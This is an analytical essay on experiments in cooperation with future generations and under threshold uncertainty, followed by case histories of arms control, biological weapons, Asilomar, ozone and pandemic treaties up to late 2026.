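Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed the Intergenerational Goods Game to test whether people would leave something for successors who could never repay them. Five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 20 units, which the researchers convert into money. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group of five. If they take more, the pool stays empty and every later group earns nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

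An equal share of the sustainable amount is 10 units, but a player can take up to 20 and always earns more by doing so. In the two-state model, the prospect of later punishment could keep selfish players cooperating. Here, the people harmed come later and cannot retaliate.

About 3,000 Americans played online for up to $1 each, on top of a fee of 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues compared three rules, starting 20 pools under each:

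- Each player decided alone.
- Each player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal, the middle one when the five are put in order.
- Three players voted in this way and had to accept the result, while the other two took what they liked without learning how the vote had gone.

| Rule | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 20% | 6% |
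| Vote binding three of the five | 70% | 32% |
| Vote binding all five | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts groups that inherited an empty pool as failures, so if an early group takes too much, every group after it also lowers the figure. Under individual choice, two of the 20 pools survived a second group and none survived a third.

Under individual choice, 68% of players cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer. But if four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. With 68% cooperating, all five members cooperate in only about 15% of randomly formed groups. At least three cooperate in 81% of groups, and three are enough to set the median. The voting rule would therefore have saved most pools even if nobody had changed their behaviour. People also cooperated more under the full vote, when 88% proposed 10 units or fewer.

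The vote did not make restraint profitable. A selfish player would have voted for 20, and three such players in a group would have emptied the pool. Voting therefore protected the pool only if most players cared about the future, a condition the economist Louis Putterman (2014) stated in the title of his commentary on the study, *A caring majority secures the future*.

Two players outside the vote can take 40 units between them, which leaves 10 for the other three. When Hauser and colleagues simulated thousands of groups from the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial one. They compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because both bind only some of those whose behaviour matters. When they made restraint more expensive or later groups less likely, full voting still kept between 71% and 94%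 of pools full.

In a blog post on the study, Hauser and Rand began with the Dalai Lama's view that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit failed because the parties did not look beyond narrow self-interest. They replied that many people are already willing to give something up for the future and that a nudge from the right institutions can help. A reader objected that a binding vote is much more than a nudge. The reader argued that no world government exists to impose such a vote, so the partial vote is the realistic model and the results are grounds for pessimism. This is a good objection. The experiment supports the Elders' faith in ordinary decency, since most players acted decently, but it also shows that this decency achieves little when a few players are free to ignore it.

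In the original game everyone knew the limit. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some players that it was 40 units and others only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, 17% of the groups that inherited a full pool passed on a full pool when they knew the limit, and 23% did when they knew only the range. With a binding vote, the figures were 88% and 85%. The study was small, with 415 players and ten pools in each condition. In simulations that reshuffled the players into new groups, uncertainty lowered the success rate under voting from 90% to 78%.

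### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators contribute if they expect others to. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) cites experiments that found them to be common in both rich and poor countries. Their presence helps explain why contributions in repeated games usually start fairly high and then decline. If everyone gives 90% of what they saw others give in the previous round, contributions fall by about two-thirds over ten rounds without anyone intending to free-ride.

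Balmford and colleagues asked their players to predict what the other four would take. For each additional unit that players expected the others to take on average, they took or proposed about 0.78 of a unit more themselves. This is a correlation, and some players may have assumed that others were like them. But players' choices also followed their prediction of whatever determined what happened to the pool, which was the average without a vote and the median with one.

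A binding vote reassures conditional cooperators because nobody can take more than they do. To measure this effect, Balmford and colleagues retrospectively applied the median rule to choices people had made without a vote. Where players knew the limit, this raised the simulated success rate only from 19% to 33%. The real vote achieved 90%, so most of the gain came from people asking for less once they knew the rule would bind everyone. Where the limit was uncertain, the rule alone accounted for more of the gain, raising success from 8% to 56%, and the real vote brought it to 78%.

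### Danger lines that nobody can locate

Many warnings about technology and the environment describe a line that humanity must not cross. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2014) tested how much it matters that nobody knows exactly where the line is. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), ten players each received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for a common fund, buying up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before buying chips, the players announced nonbinding proposals and pledges.

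When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. When they knew only that the number was between 145 and 155, four of ten succeeded. When the range was 140 to 160, 135 to 165 or 100 to 200, every group failed.

The payoffs explain where cooperation broke down. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 140 and 160, buying one more €1 chip reduces the risk of losing €15 by 5 percentage points. That is worth €0.75 to the buyer, or €0.80 with the €0.05 return, which is less than the chip costs. If the range is 145 to 155, the same chip reduces the risk by 10 percentage points and is worth €1.55, including the return. In both cases, the ten players together gain far more than €1 from the chip. Wide uncertainty therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, while a narrow range gives each player a selfish reason to pay if the others do.

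Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six, with ten groups in each condition. Each player started with $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. In two conditions, the groups received an unexpected warning before round 6 that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. The warning came midway through the game because real warnings tend to arrive late, after years of uncertainty.

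| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 (within 30%) | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 (within 10%) | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning restored contributions to the level of groups that knew the threshold from the start, and the wide warning had little effect. The rise in contributions after the narrow warning was statistically significant. The evidence that the warning prevented disasters is weaker, because with so few groups the difference between 42% and 61% could be chance.

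Under the narrow warning, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety, but most groups aimed for the midpoint of the range, which required $20 each and left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups reached the safe total. Groups that knew the threshold or received the narrow warning gave roughly what they had pledged. In the other conditions, groups pledged less than they had proposed and then gave even less.

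Non-binding promises can still help when the danger is clear. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the threshold was certain and the rich players had at first contributed nothing. Two rounds of pledges greatly improved the odds of success, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players persevere after setbacks, but committed free-riders ignored them.

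Uncertainty does not always weaken cooperation. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson had 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines play 20 rounds in groups of four. The computer checked at unpredictable moments whether a group had contributed enough that round, and a group that failed usually lost everything it had saved. Contributions were 27% higher than in a game without disasters. They were higher still when the required amount could be anything from 50 to 70 units instead of exactly 60, because groups moved towards the upper end.

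This fits the arithmetic of the poker chips. If a player had saved 200 units and faced a 40% chance of a check, contributing one more unit could protect nearly 4 units of expected savings at a net cost of 0.6 units. People pay for safety under uncertainty when their own contribution noticeably reduces a large personal loss. They have much less reason to pay when warned about a remote danger with an unknown trigger. Even in this game, groups passed only 58% of the checks.

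### Moral messages

An appeal is meant to change what people want to do without changing what they gain by doing it. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested this on 320 students at Berkeley, who played 20 rounds in pairs and changed partners every round. In each round, a student had 10 points and could put any number of them into a joint account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.4 and split it equally between the two students. If both gave everything, each earned 14 points instead of the 10 they would have earned if both gave nothing, but each point a student gave returned only 0.7 to that student.

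After round 10, each group saw one of five messages. Of the two moral messages, one stated the golden rule, that a moral action treats others as you would like them to treat you, and one said that a moral action maximises everyone's total payoff. The other three were a bare suggestion to contribute everything, a statement that game theory assumes selfish players, and a blank screen.

After the golden rule message, average contributions rose from 1.1 points in round 10 to 4.4 in round 11. They also rose from 1.8 to 3.7 after the bare suggestion and from 1.6 to 2.2 after the blank screen, so some of the increase came from the break in play and perhaps from a wish to please the experimenter. Over the next ten rounds, both moral messages did better than the bare suggestion. But their effect wore off, and by the last rounds contributions were no longer significantly higher than in the other groups.

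A second experiment, with 136 students, added penalties. After seeing what a partner had given, a student could pay a quarter of a point to take one point from that partner. Penalties alone did not stop contributions from declining over the first ten rounds. The golden rule then raised contributions by 3.1 points, and in round 20 they were still 1.9 points higher than in round 10. In groups that saw the blank screen, contributions were slightly lower in round 20 than in round 10. Across the two experiments, only the appeal and penalties together produced a sustained increase.

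Dal Bó and Dal Bó offer a plausible reason. Without penalties, a student who is angry at a free-rider can respond only by giving less, which hurts the next partner, who may have done nothing wrong. A separate way to punish lets people express anger and keep contributing. Students in the second experiment contributed more than those in the first but earned less, averaging $20.71 compared with $23.18, because each penalty took points from both the punisher and the punished.

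Two further experiments tested how the message works. In one, students knew that each of the others had at most a 50% chance of having seen the same message. The golden rule raised contributions by 1.5 points, less than half its earlier effect of 3.3. In the other, some students knew their partner had seen only a blank screen, and the golden rule still raised their contributions by 2.1 points. The message therefore changed both what people wanted to do and what they expected of others. These results are the best experimental support for making appeals in public, where every government knows the others have heard them.

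The evidence that appeals work is weaker outside the laboratory. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite three field experiments in which tax authorities or researchers appealed to taxpayers' sense of duty, and none of the appeals affected evasion. Taxpayers may have suspected the motives of an authority that wanted their money, and months may have passed between reading the appeal and filing a return. Governments that receive an open letter from abroad may likewise distrust the senders' motives and make their decisions long after reading it.

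### Wise reasoning and leading by example

Psychologists have developed ways to measure wisdom. *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, by Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, describes wise reasoning as including considering other perspectives, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, expecting circumstances to change, looking for compromise and viewing a conflict as an outsider would. The researchers ran three online studies with 634, 547 and 464 people. Each participant received $0.40 and decided once how much to contribute to a pool for a group of four. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it among the group.

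In the first study, participants described how they had handled a recent conflict with a friend, and the researchers scored the descriptions for wise reasoning. People with high scores gave more than people with low scores when they were told to think for at least ten seconds, but not when they decided quickly.

The other two studies prompted people to take an outsider's view, one by having them think about the decision in the third person and the other by showing a banner that read "bird's-eye view". Among people who kept a first-person or "here and now" view, those who took longer to decide gave less. With the outsider's view, this decline largely disappeared. Wisdom in this sense kept reflection from reducing generosity, which is a more modest effect than making people generous.

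The effects ranged from 0.17 to 0.44 standard deviations, which is small to moderate by convention. In the third study, the instruction to wait had no significant direct effect on giving, so the result depends on how long people chose to take, and slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways. Each person decided only once, so nobody knows how long the effect would last. A survey and field experiment by Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) found that wise reasoning was associated with helpful behaviour in every country they sampled, though the link was stronger in some than in others.

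The effects of leadership last longer. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined experiments in which one group member contributes first and the others see the amount before deciding. Contributions were higher and more closely matched than in groups that decided simultaneously, and the advantage persisted over the rounds. This makes sense if many followers are conditional cooperators, because they can see what the leader contributed instead of having to guess.

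Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled results from many experiments and found that followers give on average about 79% of what the leader gives. Leaders therefore benefit less than their followers, and few people want to go first. A president who limits a weapon or a technology first can likewise expect other countries to match the limit only partly, and has to explain this to voters.

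Laboratory experiments by the economist Özgür Gürerk come closest to directly comparing appeals with enforcement. Leaders who could reward or punish group members raised contributions more than leaders who could only set an example. When leaders could do both, their example added nothing to the effect of the rewards and punishments. Dal Bó and Dal Bó found that a moral message did add to the effect of penalties, so a leader's example and a moral message may work differently, or the result may depend on details of the game.

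### From players to states

In all of these games the experimenter guaranteed the rules. When a group voted, the software gave every member the median amount, and no player could hide units, dispute the count or leave. The voting experiments therefore had perfect verification and enforcement, which rival states lack. They are good evidence of what a binding rule can do once it exists, but almost no evidence of how to obtain one. The players also did not choose their rule. A state that expected to lose the vote could refuse to join, and the others would then be like the three voters whose restraint was wasted because of the two outsiders.

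Punishing a partner was also unrealistically safe. The student who did it paid a quarter of what the partner lost, and the partner could not retaliate in that round or find out who was responsible. A government that imposes sanctions on a nuclear-armed rival has to consider retaliation, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well punishment would work between states.

Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which people cooperated about as much online as in laboratories where they played for ten times as much money, which suggests that the small stakes matter little, at least within that range. But giving up 50 cents for a stranger is very different from giving up a military advantage, and no experimenter can offer that choice. Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. States know their rivals and deal with them repeatedly, so they can build trust and reputations. But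 they also remember past wars and broken treaties, and the players had no such history.

The main limitation is that the players decided on their own behalf. Balmford and colleagues point out that a country's delegates represent millions of people, that countries differ in wealth and power, and that earlier experiments found less cooperation when elected representatives made the choices. They add that behaviour in such games does not consistently predict what people do about the climate in real life, and that progress on climate change has been slow even though democracy is fairly common.

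## Case histories from nuclear weapons to pandemics

In the experiments, the researchers supplied the binding rule. Governments have to negotiate their own, and they have tried several times for technologies that could kill millions. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) argues from "the historical track record" that humanity can overcome the dangers of fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI by acting together. Sceptics answer that agreements have worked only where governments already wanted the same thing or had little to lose by giving up the technology.

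| Case | What leaders did | Shared understanding | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Washington and Moscow each wanted the other to move first | Atomic war would be a catastrophe | None agreed | Soviet bomb in 1949, then an arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The superpowers drafted it together | More nuclear states mean more danger | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than many feared |
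| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev overrode doubters at home | Nobody can win a nuclear war | Inspections at bases and factories | 2,692 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama and Medvedev signed it; Trump let it lapse | As above | Limits, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nixon gave up the American programme first | Germ weapons are abhorrent | Complaints to the Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
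| Asilomar, 1975 | Biologists paused their own work | Unknown risks call for caution | Safety rules tied to research grants | Few known breaches and no known disaster |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Washington pushed for deep cuts | Ozone loss harms everyone | Trade restrictions and a fund | About 99% of the listed chemicals phased out |
| Pandemic agreement, 2025 | WHO members adopted it; Washington left the WHO | Outbreaks need a joint response | Periodic reports; pathogen-sharing rules unfinished | Not in force by December 2026 |

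### The plan for an atomic authority

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an unusually complete plan for controlling atomic weapons. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and plant that a state could use to build a bomb. Its inspectors would have free access to all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

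The two governments could not agree on the order of these steps. President Truman told Baruch to keep the American bombs until nobody else could arm. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that all countries destroy their bombs within three months and work out controls later. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its research while the United States still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without any way to see what Stalin was building. The UN's atomic commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

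Historians disagree about how sincere either side was. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the American navy tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Neither government was willing to be vulnerable during the transition, so the lack of a mechanism cannot explain the failure.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades later the same rivals both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and together they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, those that had tested one by 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to pursue disarmament.

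The treaty requires each non-nuclear member to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify the declaration by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to notice within a month if 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. But the early inspectors checked only what a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA then wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

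Enforcement is much weaker. The IAEA's board can report a violator to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. A member can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which says it has left. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end weapons research. But the treaty's inspections helped each country to believe that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which removed one of the main reasons for building its own.

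The dispute over Iran has exposed the gap in enforcement. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that same month. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, Washington insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on facilities under inspection. Diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a document, as at the previous two conferences, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime". The treaty still stands, because its members' legal duties do not depend on such a document. But other governments will have noticed that Iran can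 now argue that accepting inspectors did not protect it from attack.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the missiles

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces is the best case for the power of leaders. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying new missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles, and Moscow refused. When American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

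Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. That November he and Reagan declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A year later, in Reykjavik, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Reagan would not restrict his planned missile shield. Gorbachev then stopped demanding limits on the shield as a condition for a deal on the missiles in Europe. In December 1987 the two men signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

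The treaty had the strictest inspections the superpowers had ever accepted. They exchanged lists of every missile and its location, watched each other destroy the missiles, and stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in each country. Short-notice visits continued for 13 years.

Leadership clearly mattered here, since three previous Soviet leaders had faced much the same choice and kept the missiles. But circumstances had also changed. The American missiles could strike Soviet territory within minutes, so Moscow had something to gain from a ban, and the Soviet economy was under strain. Giving up the missiles was also a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because both countries kept thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit the same targets.

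The bargain ended after 31 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, making accusations of its own. The last inspections had taken place in 2001, so neither government had inspectors who could settle the dispute. Meanwhile China, a growing power that was Russia's neighbour and a rival of the United States, had built many missiles in the banned range. It had never joined the treaty, and no other treaty limited its missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

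### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia. It held each to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 launchers (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*) and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but Washington never accused it of exceeding the limits, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said in the same article that the United States could detect violations with its own intelligence. The limits seem to have outlasted the inspections by several years, although each side could still watch the other by satellite and respond to a violation.

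In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. President Trump called this "a good idea" but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) records the American, Chinese and Russian positions in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. American officials said that the treaty had ignored Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and China's rapid build-up, and Trump wanted a better one. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said that the two largest powers should cut first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

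Lavrov's position is one of conditional cooperation, which could in theory hold for years. But it includes no right to inspect and no procedure for settling doubts. Gottemoeller warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them to its own missiles faster.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They repeated the sentence from Geneva and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in the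 association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He pointed out that these countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without producing any arms control. As of December, governments had still not relaunched negotiations, which the Elders had asked them to do.

*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the Geneva sentence from 1985 through a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers on 3 January 2022. After Geneva, American and Soviet officials spent two years negotiating lists, ranges and inspection rights before they had a disarmament treaty. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the 2022 statement and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The most recent use of the sentence was followed by a dialogue with no date or agenda. The sentence may have helped the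 negotiators start in the 1980s, but it did not by itself predict what would follow.

### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them unreliable in war and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer states might copy the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself.

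The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people at its height. They produced anthrax and smallpox for use in war and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Nixon had renounced biological weapons unilaterally and without inspection, and Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really stopped.

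In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. If each round of the two-state model is a year, a government gains from cheating that goes unseen for 15 years unless it gives each year at least 95% of the weight of the one before, and few governments are that patient.

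Inspecting for germ weapons is hard, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. Diplomats spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

The norm against germ weapons has had some effect. Governments do not boast of these weapons as some boast of nuclear ones, and a state that wants them has to hide them, which limits testing and training. But the strength of the norm also made the Soviet lie more useful, because other countries had given up the weapons and were not looking for them.

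### The pause at Asilomar

By 1974 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another. Eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour viruses. They worried that an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

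The pause had no enforcement mechanism and lasted only about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its money. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the institutes had certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work according to the rules.

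These scientists held back before any accident had occurred, which counts against the forecast that people act only after a disaster. But they had advantages that governments seldom have. The field was small, its members knew one another, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have exposed themselves. They also expected politicians to impose stricter rules if they didn't set their own. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they feared, so the institutes relaxed the rules within a few years. Nobody can tell whether the pause would have lasted through a decade of evidence that the experiments were both profitable and deadly.

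The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference left germ warfare off the agenda. While American biologists were debating whether to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, was preparing to do it in secret. The professional norm did not restrain Biopreparat's scientists, because their employer rewarded them for breaking it.

### The Montreal Protocol

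In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The hole's cause was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

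The sceptics have a strong explanation for this success. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined. With benefits 65 times the costs, the United States stood to gain by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders still had to recognise this. Reagan's interior secretary reportedly favoured hats and sunglasses instead, but Reagan approved the tougher position.

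Other countries saw the matter differently, and the treaty gave them reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. China and India, which planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

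The rules also helped bring about the substitutes, so saying that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were cheap gets cause and effect partly backwards. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in the mid-1980s and said that it could have substitutes in about five years if there were a market for them.

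Two further features helped the treaty last. First, members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, much like the binding vote in the experiments. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, mention these procedures among the ways treaties can tighten step by step. Second, scientists can check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. Members have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals on the original lists, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

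### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions. This timing fits the forecast that governments act after a disaster. The Elders' letter asking for a treaty came more than two years later, in 2024, so it cannot have started the talks. Members adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO.

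In the committee that approved the text of the treaty on sharing vaccines, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland and Iran. The United States, home to many of the world's largest drug companies, took no part and so is outside the treaty. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, and it left in January 2026. Argentina also announced that it would leave.

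Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, describe how little the pandemic agreement does to check whether members meet their obligations. The negotiators removed the word "compliance" and settled for "monitoring implementation". Members need only report periodically, and a later conference of members will decide what the reports must contain. The checks under the WHO's older health rules are not much better. Countries grade their own readiness, and critics have shown that the grades are easy to manipulate. Outside experts and, in a pilot scheme, other governments can check the grades, but only in countries that volunteer. The new agreement also explicitly denies the WHO the power to order a government to do anything, so a country that concealed an outbreak would face no penalty under it. Deol and colleagues still think that clear duties and outside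 scrutiny can influence governments without penalties, and recommend that members start building independent monitoring now.

Even these duties do not apply yet. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on pathogens, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. Countries where a new virus appears are supposed to share samples and genetic sequences quickly so that companies elsewhere can develop vaccines. But in 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the vaccine made from them. The annex would promise such countries a share of the products. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers are to aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

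Members disagree about how firmly to bind the companies. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that an African and a European proposal both include legally binding contracts, but differ on where to keep the data, on what terms to release them and when a user's obligations begin. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and many want complete contracts in the annex. The alternative is to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. When talks resumed in September, almost every regional group that spoke asked for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

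A contract could bind an American company that wanted pathogen samples, even though the US government had stayed out of the agreement. Contracts could therefore do part of what trade restrictions did for the ozone treaty. But a company that could get the genetic sequence from an open database would have little reason to sign, which is why the negotiators argue so hard about data.

The appeals continued in June, when the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked heads of government to help the world "finish what it started". The September session closed without consensus, but delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were moving closer and that they saw no reason to rush (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits,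 according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members now aim to finish by May 2027, two years after they adopted the agreement.

### Concerted action or convenient interests

Bess lists the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention among steps that "have fallen far short of what is needed", and he blames a world in which every nation fends for itself. He is still hopeful, mainly because of the growth of international law and institutions since 1920, the green movement, and the European Union, whose members went from world war to a partial union in about four decades. He compares small deliberate reforms to compound interest and imagines a mature system of world government by about 2150.

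Gains in international cooperation can build on each other only if they last. Since 2019 the INF Treaty and New START have both ended, and the WHO has lost its largest government funder, the United States. Bess expects setbacks, but his timescale is so long that almost any setback is compatible with his view. European integration is also a less encouraging example for rival powers than it seems, because its founding members were democracies that shared an enemy and had the protection of American troops.

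The ozone treaty fits Bess's reading best, because governments acted together before most of the harm had occurred and built a mechanism that brought in reluctant countries. The missile treaty also fits if a 31-year bargain between enemies counts as overcoming a danger.

The sceptics can explain why the Baruch Plan failed, why the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation and why the United States was enthusiastic about saving the ozone layer. They have more trouble with China and India, whose interests aligned only after others had offered them money and threatened their trade. Their reasoning also risks being circular, since anyone can look at a successful treaty and conclude that interests must have been aligned. The American cost estimate is better evidence because it does not depend on knowing that the treaty worked.

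Germ weapons fit neither reading. Governments acted together to ban them, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. By the sceptics' logic the ban should have succeeded, since the weapons seemed to have little military value and the superpowers had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Asilomar is awkward in a different way, because the scientists gave up work they badly wanted to do, with no substitute for it, before anyone could punish them.

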